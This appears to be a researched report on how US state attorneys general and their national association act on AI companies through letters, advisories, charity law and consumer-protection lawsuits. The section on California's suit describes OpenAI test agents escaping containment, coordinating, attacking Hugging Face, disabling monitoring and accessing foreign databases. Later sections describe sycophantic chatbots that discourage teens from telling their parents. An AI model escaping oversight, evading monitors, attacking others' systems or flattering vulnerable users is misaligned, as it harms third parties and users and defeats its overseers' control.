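# The National Association of Attorneys General and State Attorney General Action on AI

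## What state attorneys general and their national association can do

A state attorney general (AG) is the chief legal officer of a US state or territory. The AG advises the state's agencies and legislature, represents the state in court and enforces many of the laws that protect the public. The 56 AGs serve the 50 states, the District of Columbia and five territories. None works for the US Attorney General, who heads the federal Justice Department. In 2025 and 2026, state AGs became some of the most active enforcers against companies that make artificial intelligence (AI) systems, while Congress had passed no general AI law. They have acted alone, in coalitions and through the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), the nonpartisan body they belong to.

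### The office and its reach

Voters elect the AG in 43 states, according to NAAG. The governor appoints the AG in Alaska, Hawaii, New Hampshire, New Jersey and Wyoming, Maine's legislature elects one by secret ballot, and Tennessee's Supreme Court appoints one. An elected AG does not answer to the governor and may come from the other party. According to the law review article *Does Method Matter?* (2025), elected AGs are also more likely than appointed ones to run for higher office later, which gives them a reason to take cases the public will notice.

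Elections can therefore change what a company faces. Eleven new AGs take office in January 2027, and Democrats will hold 29 offices to the Republicans' 22, according to the law firm WilmerHale's client alert *2026 State Attorney General Elections* (2026). Democrats gained Georgia, Iowa, Ohio, Texas and, if the expected result holds, Kansas. The firm found "a degree of AI skepticism" among many of the new AGs and told companies to expect more scrutiny of AI-related harm to consumers. Some offices are already adding staff for this work. New York's AG, Letitia James, set up a unit in November 2026 to enforce state AI laws and investigate possible harms, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

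Most AGs are not their state's main criminal prosecutor. *State Attorneys General* (Lama, 2019) points out that local prosecutors belong to the AG's office only in Alaska, Delaware and Rhode Island. Elsewhere, the AG may have little criminal jurisdiction. AGs usually pursue companies in civil cases under the state's consumer protection law. Every state has such a law, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices.

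These statutes can apply to a company headquartered in another state. Under the US Constitution, a state court can hear a case against an outside company if the company deliberately served that state's market and the claim arises from, or relates to, what it did there. In 2021 the Supreme Court applied this rule to Ford, which had to defend lawsuits in Montana and Minnesota over accidents there, although it had first sold the cars elsewhere. A chatbot company that sells subscriptions to people in Utah will usually meet the test in Utah. It is less clear whether a developer that only publishes a model for others to build on would meet it. Each AG enforces their own state's law, so a nationwide case normally takes the form of a multistate action, in which several offices coordinate their investigations or lawsuits.

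### How a case runs

A case often starts with a consumer's complaint, a news report or a tip from an employee. If the AG's staff suspect a violation, they can send a civil investigative demand, an order similar to a subpoena that requires documents or answers before any lawsuit. An AI company might have to hand over safety tests, internal messages about a known problem, or records of what users reported. The company can negotiate the scope or ask a court to narrow the demand, and the AG can ask a court to enforce it. A demand is not a finding of wrongdoing. Many investigations stay confidential at this stage, and the public may learn of one only when it ends.

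The AG and the company usually negotiate next, and many cases settle, often without the company admitting that it broke the law. Some settlements are consent judgments, which a judge signs and can enforce like any other court order. Others are written promises to the AG, which have different names in different states. If the two sides cannot agree, the AG files a lawsuit and has to prove the violation. A court can then order the company to stop or change a practice, refund consumers, and pay civil penalties to the state.

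What the AG has to prove depends on the state's statute, but many states follow the tests of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency. A practice is **deceptive** if a statement or omission is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. The AG generally does not need to show that the company meant to deceive anyone. For example, if a company advertises an app as safe for teenagers when its own tests suggest it isn't, the case would depend on what a reasonable parent would take "safe" to mean and whether that parent would have acted differently if they had known the test results.

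A practice is **unfair** under the federal test if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. A practice can be unfair even if the company made no false statement. In a chatbot case, the argument is likely to center on whether a child could have avoided the harm and whether the product's usefulness to everyone else outweighs it. Some states keep an older, looser test, under which a court asks whether the conduct offends public policy, whether it is immoral, unethical, oppressive or unscrupulous, and how badly it injures consumers.

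Penalties can become very large because the statutes set them per violation. California's Unfair Competition Law has long allowed up to $2,500 for each one. If a court found 100,000 violations, the maximum would be:

100,000 × $2,500 = $250 million

California's false advertising law has the same maximum, and the state can collect under both, so the same conduct could in principle cost $500 million. These are upper limits, and the judge has to consider how serious, lengthy and deliberate the misconduct was, and what the company can afford. The two sides also fight over what counts as one violation, because counting advertisements, sales or users gives different totals. In a case over the marketing of pelvic mesh implants, a California judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $1,250 for each of about 275,000 violations, or some $344 million. An appeals court threw out some of the violations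 in 2022, reducing the penalty to about $302 million.

Settlements have been even larger. *2025's Most Notable State AG Activity By The Numbers* (Weaver, Cease and Kromm, 2026) lists two that the Texas AG's office won on its own, $1.375 billion from Google over data privacy and $1.4 billion from Meta over facial recognition data. It also lists the $7.4 billion opioid settlement that 55 AGs signed with Purdue Pharma and the Sackler family. None of these cases concerned a chatbot, but they explain why large technology companies take AGs' letters seriously.

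### The National Association of Attorneys General

Toth (2018), in *The National Association of Attorneys General*, traces NAAG to a September 1907 meeting in St. Louis, where AGs discussed working together on antitrust issues involving Standard Oil. The association had no staff of its own until 1971 and opened its own Washington office in 1980. Its role grew with the 1998 settlement between 46 states and the four largest American tobacco companies, and it still helps administer that settlement.

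All 56 AGs and their staff are members of NAAG. Thirteen AGs sit on its governing committee, and the party caucuses nominate the officers so that the presidency changes party every year (NAAG, *Executive Committee*). The president for 2026 is William Tong, a Connecticut Democrat, and the president-elect is Marty Jackley, a South Dakota Republican (State AG Report, *Leadership Changes at NAAG and RAGA, New Appointments in Virginia AG Office*).

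NAAG's money comes from investments originally funded by court settlements, members' fees and conference registrations. NAAG says it takes no donations or sponsorships from corporations or lobbyists. It also holds several restricted funds on its members' behalf, and nearly 97% of that money cannot go to its own operations. Some of it pays for enforcement. When the consulting firm McKinsey settled with the states over opioids, NAAG received $15 million, $7 million of which repaid a fund that had made grants to AGs for opioid investigations.

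Some Republican AGs have criticized this arrangement. In May 2022 eight of them, led by Kentucky's Daniel Cameron, complained of "increasingly partisan programming" and a culture of suing businesses for profit, and asked for more openness about the funds, according to Regulatory Oversight's *Eight Republican AGs Express Concerns About Perceived Liberal Partisanship at NAAG* (2022). Alabama's AG had left the association in 2021, and the AGs of Texas, Missouri, Montana and Arizona announced in 2022 that they were leaving. Herbert Slatery, then Tennessee's Republican AG, replied that four of the association's last seven presidents had been Republicans, as Kelley Drye's *State Attorneys General Defend NAAG* reported, but his reply addresses the complaint about leadership better than the one about money.

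NAAG's practical value to an AG's office is its staff and training. Its training institute grew from 13 courses in 2008 to 105 in 2016–17, when more than 5,000 students attended. The courses are free to AG offices. Staff lawyers help AGs prepare for the US Supreme Court by editing briefs and holding practice arguments. Others specialize in bankruptcy, and NAAG lawyers have taken part in the Character.AI bankruptcy. NAAG is often the central point of contact in multistate actions. It also publishes a digest on AI and emerging technology.

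NAAG cannot regulate or prosecute anyone, issue civil investigative demands, or impose penalties. It is not a party to lawsuits or settlements, and it refers consumers with complaints to their own AG. Any legal threat behind its letters comes from the AGs who sign them.

### How the AGs write a joint letter

AGs often warn an industry or lobby Congress with a sign-on letter, a joint letter that each AG chooses whether to sign. AGs and their staff, not NAAG, draft these letters, and they use the association to organize calls and collect signatures, according to Kelley Drye's *State Attorneys General NAAG About Consumer Protection*.

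Under the procedure that NAAG (2026) issued in May, at least two Democratic and two Republican AGs must sponsor a letter before the association will circulate it. In 2018, one sponsor from each party was enough. The sponsors supply the draft and a summary for their colleagues, and they must allow at least ten business days for replies. Each office logs in to confirm or reject the letter. Nobody can change the text once it has gone out, not even to correct the grammar, because any change voids the signatures and restarts the process. An AG who dislikes a paragraph at that point can only decline to sign, so AGs have to negotiate the wording before the letter circulates.

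If a letter has 36 signatures by the deadline, it goes on NAAG letterhead, and the association sends it and coordinates the publicity. With fewer, it goes back to its sponsors, who send it themselves under their own state seals. Neither party can reach 36 alone. Even after the 2026 elections, all 29 Democrats and all five territorial AGs together would come to 34.

Some of the AI letters meet the signature threshold and others fall short. Forty-four attorneys general signed the August 2025 letter on child safety in NAAG's *Bipartisan Coalition of State Attorneys General Issues Letter to AI Industry Leaders* (2025), and exactly 36 signed the letter to Congress in NAAG's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*. In January 2026, North Carolina's attorney general, Jeff Jackson, led a group of 35 in writing to Elon Musk's company xAI about sexual images, according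 to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition Demanding xAI Stop Creating* (2026). A September 2026 letter asking Congress for federal AI rules had 26 signatures, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026).

The letterhead shows how broad the support is but adds no legal force. A company breaks no law by ignoring a letter from 44 AGs, but it then has notice of the problem from 44 offices that can each open an investigation. A letter from five AGs carries the same risk in those five states.

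### Two task forces and the Attorney General Alliance

AGs have also tried to shape AI policy before harm occurs. In 2024, Washington State's legislature created an AI Task Force, run by the AG's office, which advises lawmakers but cannot make rules. The recommendations in its December 2025 interim report included requiring AI developers to disclose information about their training data and police forces to disclose the AI tools they use. The task force has also worked on a proposal about minors and companion chatbots, which are programs designed to act as a friend or partner. According to a meeting summary on the website Citizen Portal, members generally supported the approach but wanted it to cover only companion chatbots, not search engines or other chatbots. They postponed the vote to a later meeting.

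The other task force is national and includes AI companies. Jackson and Utah's Republican AG, Derek Brown, announced it on November 13, 2025, with OpenAI and Microsoft as partners (North Carolina Department of Justice, *Attorneys General Jeff Jackson and Derek Brown Launch Nationwide Bipartisan AI Task Force*, 2025). It is meant to identify new problems, develop "basic safeguards" that developers should follow, and give AGs a standing forum on AI. Both companies had received the child safety letter, which Jackson helped to lead, less than three months earlier. The task force first met in January 2026, and in May its web page still listed its aims but no finished safeguards (Attorney General Alliance, *AI Task Force*). Jackson was still its co-leader in September (Eastwood, *A.G. Jackson Urges Congress To Establish Federal AI Regulations*, 2026).

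The Attorney General Alliance, which helps run this second task force, is separate from NAAG. It began in 1982 as a group of western AGs and now works nationwide. Unlike NAAG, it gets most of its revenue from corporate sponsors, including companies that AGs investigate or sue. Meta, Amazon and TikTok were among the sponsors of its 2022 annual meeting. In his resignation letter that June, Chris Toth, the NAAG director who wrote the association's history, called the Alliance "a vessel for lobbying and a threat to the ethics of state attorneys general." Toth was leading a rival organization at the time, but the sponsorships are not in dispute.

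The Alliance presents contact with industry as part of the purpose. It describes the AI Task Force as a "multi-sector effort" in which policymakers, law enforcement and companies can work together on AI problems while protecting consumers. Delaware's AG, Kathy Jennings, whose 2023 trip to South Africa the Alliance paid for, has said that no taxpayer money was spent on her flights, but the objection is to corporate money. It is reasonable for AGs to learn how AI systems work from the people who build them, but they could do that without the sponsorships.

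## How existing law is applied to AI companies

Between April 2024 and January 2025, the AGs of Massachusetts, Oregon, New Jersey and California published legal advisories stating that laws written before modern AI existed already cover it. Massachusetts's AG was the first, telling companies that a false claim about an AI system's reliability can be a deceptive practice. New Jersey's AG focused on discrimination, saying that an employer or landlord can be liable for a biased tool even if another company built it. Oregon's AG listed the consumer protection, privacy and civil rights laws that businesses should check. California's AG, Rob Bonta, issued two advisories, one of them for health care. Clough (2025) reported his accompanying warning in *California's AG Warns Businesses State Is Not AI 'Wild West'*.

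An advisory explains to companies how the AG reads the law, but it does not bind a court, and a judge may read the law differently. What AGs have obtained in actual cases therefore matters more.

### Cases about AI products and their uses

A company that exaggerates its AI's accuracy can be liable for deception if the claim is likely to mislead customers and affect what they buy. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals software that summarizes patients' records. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which the Texas AG alleged was probably inaccurate. In the September 2024 settlement, Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but it agreed to explain how it calculates such figures and to tell customers about known risks.

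In lending, an AG may be able to prove discrimination without showing intent if a model put a protected group at a disadvantage without a good enough business reason. Massachusetts alleged that Earnest Operations, a student loan company, disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using a model that factored in the average default rate at an applicant's college, and that Earnest had not tested the model for this effect. Earnest denied the allegations, paid $2.5 million in July 2025 and agreed to test its models.

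Price-fixing cases require proof of an agreement between competitors, which is harder to establish when landlords all deal with the same software company instead of with each other. Several states sued RealPage, alleging that its rent-setting software let landlords pool private data and keep rents high, which RealPage denied. In November 2025, nine states obtained $7 million from Greystar, the largest US landlord, which also agreed to stop using software that relies on competitors' private data to set rents.

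Illinois's biometric privacy law lets people sue a company that collected scans of their faces without consent, without having to show any further harm. Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition database from billions of online photos, settled a class action by offering class members a 23% stake in the company instead of cash. The AGs of 22 states and the District of Columbia objected that the stake might be worth little and that the deal did not make Clearview change its practices, but a federal judge approved the settlement in March 2025.

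To convict someone of voter suppression in New Hampshire, prosecutors must prove that the person knowingly used deception to try to keep others from voting. Two days before the state's January 2024 primary, robocalls with an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged Democrats to save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted arranging the calls. The state attorney general's office charged him with 13 felonies and 13 misdemeanors, and a jury acquitted him of all of them in June 2025. The Federal Communications Commission had already fined him $6 million.

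Of the state cases here, only Kramer's reached a verdict, and the state lost. The settlements show that companies will pay or change their practices to end a case, but not whether a court would have agreed with the AG. The cases all concern a finished product or something a person did with one. Two other kinds of law have let AGs look at how a company develops its models.

### Charity law and OpenAI's restructuring

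OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most tasks, benefits all of humanity. A charity has no shareholders who could sue if its directors gave away its assets or abandoned its purpose, so state law makes the AG responsible for holding them to account. The AG examines whether the directors are using the charity's assets for their intended purpose and whether the charity gets a fair price for anything it gives up. The AG does not have to show that the charity deceived or injured anyone.

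The AGs of Delaware and California both had this authority over OpenAI. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, where the AG represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity," according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Its headquarters are in California, where the AG supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state, including those incorporated elsewhere.

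OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of its commercial business. Jennings opened a review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. In California, more than 50 organizations asked Bonta to halt the conversion and protect up to $300 billion in charitable assets, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*. In May, OpenAI (2025) told Bonta in reply that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" and that the nonprofit would stay in control. By then it had dropped the original plan, a change Jennings attributes to pressure from her and Bonta.

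Under the new plan, the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. In October 2025 both AGs agreed not to object, in return for commitments on control and safety. The main ones are:

- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
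- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit. It can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend every meeting of the company's board but may not be a member of it.

These commitments are unusual for a state official to secure because they limit what a leading AI developer's directors may consider when deciding whether a model is safe.

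California's version is a signed contract with OpenAI, the Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Either side can take a dispute to the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither can end the agreement alone. OpenAI must give the AG 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents to certain major changes, including a change of control or of the company's mission. The AG can hire experts to review such a change at the nonprofit's expense. Senior OpenAI staff must be available to meet the AG's office every quarter, and the company must report publicly on its progress toward the mission every year.

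The agreement sets no penalty for breaking these promises, and it entitles the AGs to notice of changes but not to veto them. An AG who disliked a change would have to go to court within three weeks or try to undo it afterwards. It could also be hard to prove that directors broke the rule on safety decisions, because the rule is about what they considered, and board minutes are unlikely to record that they put profit first. However, Bonta relied on what OpenAI had told him when he agreed not to object, and he reserved his rights if any of it proved wrong.

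Critics doubt that the nonprofit can act independently. Its control lasts only as long as it holds a special class of shares, and its own board decides whether to give them up. A September review by Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigned against the restructuring, found that Kolter was the only member of that board who did not also sit on the company's board. The agreement required a second such director within a year, but OpenAI had not named one after ten months. The group also found no public sign that the nonprofit had staff to oversee the company, and the safety committee's members are part-time. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) describes another campaign, in which more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic organizations asked Bonta in May to revisit the deal.

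Some evidence supports the other side. Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally asked for a model to be delayed twice, and that the company had not pushed back. Even Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the final deal "a substantial improvement" on the first proposal. But people who sit on both boards are in effect supervising themselves, and the training in their separate duties that the agreement also requires cannot fully fix that.

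The power to halt a release also cannot prevent any harm a model causes before anyone proposes to release it, as became clear in July 2026.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

That month, AI agents (programs that can carry out long tasks on their own) running on experimental OpenAI models got out of the closed environment in which the company was testing them. They attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, for about two and a half days and copied some of its private code. Roughly 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate with each other, and about 700 joined the attack, according to Not For Private Gain. OpenAI disclosed the incident on July 21 and has said it did not realize it had lost control of the agents until Hugging Face told it about the attack.

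Bonta's office opened an investigation in September. Other AGs jointly demanded more information about the incident, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. On November 16 Bonta sued OpenAI's nonprofit and its for-profit company in San Francisco Superior Court. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general statutes on its first page, the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance provision from 1872. That page does not mention charity law or SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier developers. As of early December 2026, no court had ruled on the claims.

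Bonta alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, but failed to follow its own policies. In particular, he alleges that it did not carry out the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). He also says OpenAI removed some protections during testing and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped.

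OpenAI's disclosures support part of this. According to Not For Private Gain, the company acknowledged that its monitors of the models' written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident." Its staff also connected suspicious activity to the testing on June 27 but advised that they did not need to stop it.

OpenAI may argue that statements about its research are not advertising. California's Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from Nike in 2002. It held that Nike's public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories could count as commercial speech, so the state's laws against misleading consumers could apply. OpenAI could also argue that paying customers do not choose ChatGPT based on how the company tests other models. That argument is stronger for ordinary users than for businesses, which may well care about a supplier's security. Hugging Face could not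 have avoided this risk by choosing a different chatbot, which helps Bonta on the unfairness claim.

Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Not all of these incidents were attacks on other companies, and the case may depend on how serious the rest were. Some of the others he describes are serious, including unauthorized access to foreign government databases that held health information and an attack on OpenAI's own systems. If he can prove these, OpenAI will have difficulty presenting the Hugging Face incident as a single accident.

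Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, California's equivalent of a civil investigative demand, on September 30. He alleges that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and sent mostly public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. The public cannot check either account without seeing what OpenAI handed over. The lawsuit gives Bonta another way to get the documents, because each side can demand relevant evidence from the other and ask the judge to enforce the demand.

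**The relief.** Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, end the alleged nuisance and give up profits from the conduct, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. He is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 from each of the two defendants for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the total would be:

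80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

That would be trivial for OpenAI. Counting every customer who saw a misleading statement could produce a far larger figure, but a court order to change its practices is likely to matter more. A judge could, for example, require OpenAI to monitor all its tests or let an outside expert inspect them.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the incident OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that act against its instructions or goals. Anthropic's and Meta's models have also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, so he is right that the problem is not limited to OpenAI. But a company usually cannot defend itself by showing that its competitors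 did the same, and Not For Private Gain judged OpenAI's incident to be arguably the most serious.

The suit might lead developers to publish less about safety problems if they expect an AG to quote their reports in court. OpenAI hints at this concern in its answer. Bonta relies partly on problems that the company itself reported, including its October disclosure that agents inside OpenAI had been able to disable monitoring. The deception claim also gives developers a reason to promise less about safety, since they could be accused of breaking those promises.

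### Whether public nuisance law fits

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public, such as a factory filling a neighborhood with fumes. In California, the state must show that the interference is substantial, that it affects a community or a considerable number of people, and that the defendant caused or helped create it. The court can then order the defendant to end the problem or pay to have it fixed. The theory has become popular in AI cases. NBC Palm Springs (2026) reported that Florida's June 2026 suit over ChatGPT includes a nuisance claim.

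Governments have had mixed results using this law against product makers and sellers. The clearest success in California was over lead paint. In 2017 an appeals court upheld a ruling against three companies that had promoted the paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous, and they later settled for $305 million. Rhode Island's Supreme Court rejected a similar case in 2008, partly because the companies no longer controlled the paint once they had sold it.

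The opioid cases split in much the same way. Oklahoma won $465 million from Johnson & Johnson at trial, but the state's Supreme Court threw out the award in 2021, holding that nuisance law did not cover the making and selling of a lawful product. The same year, a California judge ruled for four drug companies because the local governments suing them had not proved that misleading marketing led to medically inappropriate prescriptions. In 2022 San Francisco won a nuisance ruling against Walgreens over how its pharmacies had filled prescriptions, and the company settled for $230 million. In 2024 Ohio's Supreme Court held that the state's product liability law barred such nuisance claims. Many other opioid cases settled, so the money states received is a poor guide to how strong their nuisance claims were.

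California's claim against OpenAI avoids some of these problems. OpenAI was running the tests itself, on its own models, so Bonta has a simpler case on control and causation than the states had against drug companies, whose products did harm after they left the companies' hands and doctors and patients made their own choices. Careless testing that damages other people's property is also closer to a factory giving off fumes than selling pills is.

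The weakest part of the public nuisance claim is the public right. Hugging Face is a private company, and breaking into its computers is ordinarily a wrong against that company, not the public. Bonta argues that the testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state points to power grids, hospitals and financial institutions as possible targets. But most of that harm has not happened. Courts can act against a danger before it causes an injury, as they have with badly stored explosives, but they usually want strong evidence that the harm is likely. The other incidents will therefore matter here too, especially if they affected many people or if new ones have occurred since OpenAI strengthened its safeguards.

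A judge may also hesitate to supervise AI research. How to remove lead paint from a house is fairly clear, but researchers still disagree about how to contain an advanced model. The state could partly avoid this problem by asking the court to hold OpenAI to the safeguards it has already promised. Bonta could also change how OpenAI tests its models without winning the nuisance claim, because a court can order a company to change its practices under the Unfair Competition Law alone. The claim that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards is more conventional than the nuisance claim and looks more likely to succeed.

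## Chatbots, children and sexual images: from warning letters to lawsuits

Most of the other state lawsuits against AI developers are about what chatbots say to users, especially children. Before suing, AGs spent more than two years writing letters, first to Congress and then to companies. The earliest letters were about sexual images.

### Letters about sexual images

In September 2023, 54 AGs asked Congress to create an expert commission on how people use AI to exploit children. They also wanted the laws on child sexual abuse material to explicitly cover AI-generated images. A bill to create the commission followed, according to NAAG (2024), but it had not passed when that Congress ended.

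On August 22, 2025, 47 AGs wrote to search engines and payment companies about "nudify" tools, which turn ordinary photos of people into fake nudes. Kentucky, Massachusetts, New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Utah and Vermont led the effort (NAAG, 2025). The recipients included Google, Microsoft, Yahoo, PayPal and Apple, according to *47 AGs Push Search, Payment Platforms To Stop 'Deepfakes'* (Berg, 2025).

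The AGs asked the search engines to restrict searches such as "undress apps," as they already do for "how to build a bomb," according to the local news site Vinton Today. They asked the payment companies to cut off sellers found to be connected to these tools. The people behind nudify apps are often anonymous or abroad, which makes them hard to sue, but they still need customers to find and pay them. The letters contained no threats, and the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta to Companies* (2025) described them as an attempt to open a line of communication.

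In January 2026, 35 AGs wrote to xAI about sexual images made by its own chatbot, Grok. Users of X, the social network xAI owns, had been asking Grok to undress women and children in photos, and Grok posted the results publicly. The AGs wanted xAI to make Grok incapable of producing such images, remove those it had already made, act against the users responsible and let people stop Grok from editing their photos. California and Arizona had already opened investigations, and Bonta had ordered xAI to stop.

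### Letters about chatbots

In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. On August 25, 44 AGs wrote to Meta and other AI companies, including Google, Apple, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Perplexity AI and xAI. The AGs of Tennessee, Illinois, North Carolina and South Carolina sponsored the letter. The 44 AGs told the companies to treat children as a parent would, but they did not propose any specific enforcement action, according to NAAG.

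A much more demanding letter followed on December 9, 2025, from 42 AGs to 13 companies: Anthropic, Apple, Chai AI, Character Technologies (which runs Character.AI), Google, Luka, Meta, Microsoft, Nomi AI, OpenAI, Perplexity AI, Replika and xAI. Pennsylvania, New Jersey, West Virginia and Massachusetts led the group, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter* (2025). The letter cited several deaths that news reports had linked to chatbots, including the suicides of a 14-year-old in Florida and a 16-year-old in California.

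The Attorneys General (2025) blamed part of the problem on how companies train their models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model learns to give the kinds of answers people rate highly. People often like to hear that they are right, so a model can learn to agree with them even when they are wrong. Such sycophantic outputs may be harmless when someone asks about a poem but dangerous when someone is suicidal or paranoid. The letter also covered "delusional" outputs, meaning ones that are false or likely to mislead, including a chatbot's claims to be a real person.

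The AGs gave the companies until January 16, 2026, to commit to 16 changes. The main ones were:

- **Testing:** Check models for these outputs before release, and publish the results before a rollout.
- **Audits:** Submit models to independent audits that state and federal regulators can review. Let academics and civil society groups test models before release and publish their findings without the company's approval.
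- **Incident reporting:** Keep a public log of incidents and the corrective measures taken, and publish response times, such as 24 hours for high-risk outputs. Tell users if they saw a potentially harmful output.
- **Recalls:** Withdraw a product if the company cannot stop dangerous outputs.
- **Warnings:** Show a permanent warning on the screen where users type.
- **Management:** Keep decisions about safety separate from decisions about revenue, and make named executives responsible for safety.
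- **Children:** Tailor conversations to the user's age, and prevent outputs that encourage grooming, drug use, violence, self-harm or secrecy from parents.

Some of these would be hard to follow literally. A wrong date for a battle is a "delusional" output under the letter's definition, and no company could log every such mistake. The audits and the log of serious incidents are more practical, and would give AGs evidence they otherwise have to demand through an investigation.

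The letter also listed laws the AGs thought the companies might be breaking, including the duty to warn users of risks, the rules on defective products, consumer protection law and children's privacy law. The AGs added that a chatbot's output could violate criminal laws, for example by encouraging someone to commit a crime, or state laws against giving mental health advice without a license.

### What the companies changed

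Several companies made significant changes, but the letters were only one of the pressures on them. Meta removed the passages about romantic conversations after Reuters asked about them. Days after the August letter, Meta said it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or romance with teenagers, but by then a US senator had also opened an inquiry. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, the month after the parents of the 16-year-old in California sued the company.

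Character.AI went furthest, barring users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters in late 2025. It called its approach "more conservative than our peers," according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. Bereaved parents had already sued the company, the FTC had demanded information from it, and California had just passed a law on companion chatbots.

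It is even harder to credit the joint letter for the change to Grok. xAI announced in mid-January, about a week before the 35 AGs wrote, that it would stop Grok from putting real people into revealing clothing. California's investigation may have had more influence, but British regulators were also investigating, and Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok.

The letters were a better guide to which states would sue. By November 2026, 11 states had sued Character.AI or OpenAI over harm to chatbot users. All but Kansas had signed the August 2025 letter, the December letter or both. The letters also make it harder for a company to say it did not know about the danger, which could mean a larger penalty if it loses in court.

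### The lawsuits

Kentucky's Republican AG, Russell Coleman, sued Character.AI in January 2026, alleging that it collected data from children under 13 without their parents' verified consent. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that he also accuses the company of using what minors told its chatbots, including personal and emotional disclosures, to improve its model, and of concealing this. In public, the company has mainly responded to criticism over children by saying that it has since restricted their use of its chatbots. Those restrictions may help it resist an order to change its practices, but they do not answer the claims about what it did before.

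Florida sued OpenAI in June. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued the company, each in its own courts. All eight AGs are Republicans except Arizona's Kris Mayes, a Democrat. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer who founded the Social Media Victims Law Center, called the eight suits the most significant coordinated state action yet against an AI company. Oregon's Democratic AG sued over child safety in November, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety*.

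The October suits allege that ChatGPT has given dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to hurt themselves or others. The states say chatbots pretend to be agreeable and compassionate while preying on vulnerable people (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information with it and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents, the authorities or friends. The suits also mention the agents that escaped OpenAI's testing, and Idaho warns of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse."

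The cases rest mainly on two ordinary parts of consumer protection law, unfairness and deception. The states say ChatGPT's design is unfair because it puts users at foreseeable risk, and a lonely 14-year-old may not recognize that a chatbot is flattering them, let alone avoid the harm. They also say OpenAI deceived the public by suggesting that it tested ChatGPT adequately. The Arizona Attorney General's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans* puts the deception claim in its title. The two claims support each other because a parent who trusts a company's safety assurances has less reason to supervise a child.

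In May 2025 OpenAI explained that it had withdrawn an update that made ChatGPT too agreeable, and it acknowledged that such behavior could raise concerns about mental health and emotional reliance. The December letter cites that explanation. The states could use it to argue that OpenAI knew about the risk, and OpenAI could use it to show that it corrects mistakes and discusses them openly.

OpenAI says ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, and that anyone under 18 needs permission from a parent or guardian. Its version for teenagers, introduced in August 2026, is meant to reduce their exposure to self-harm, violence, eating disorders and explicit sexual content. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports the company's claims that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers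 spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on it. But we can learn little from an average about the few who talk to it for hours, the users the states are most worried about.

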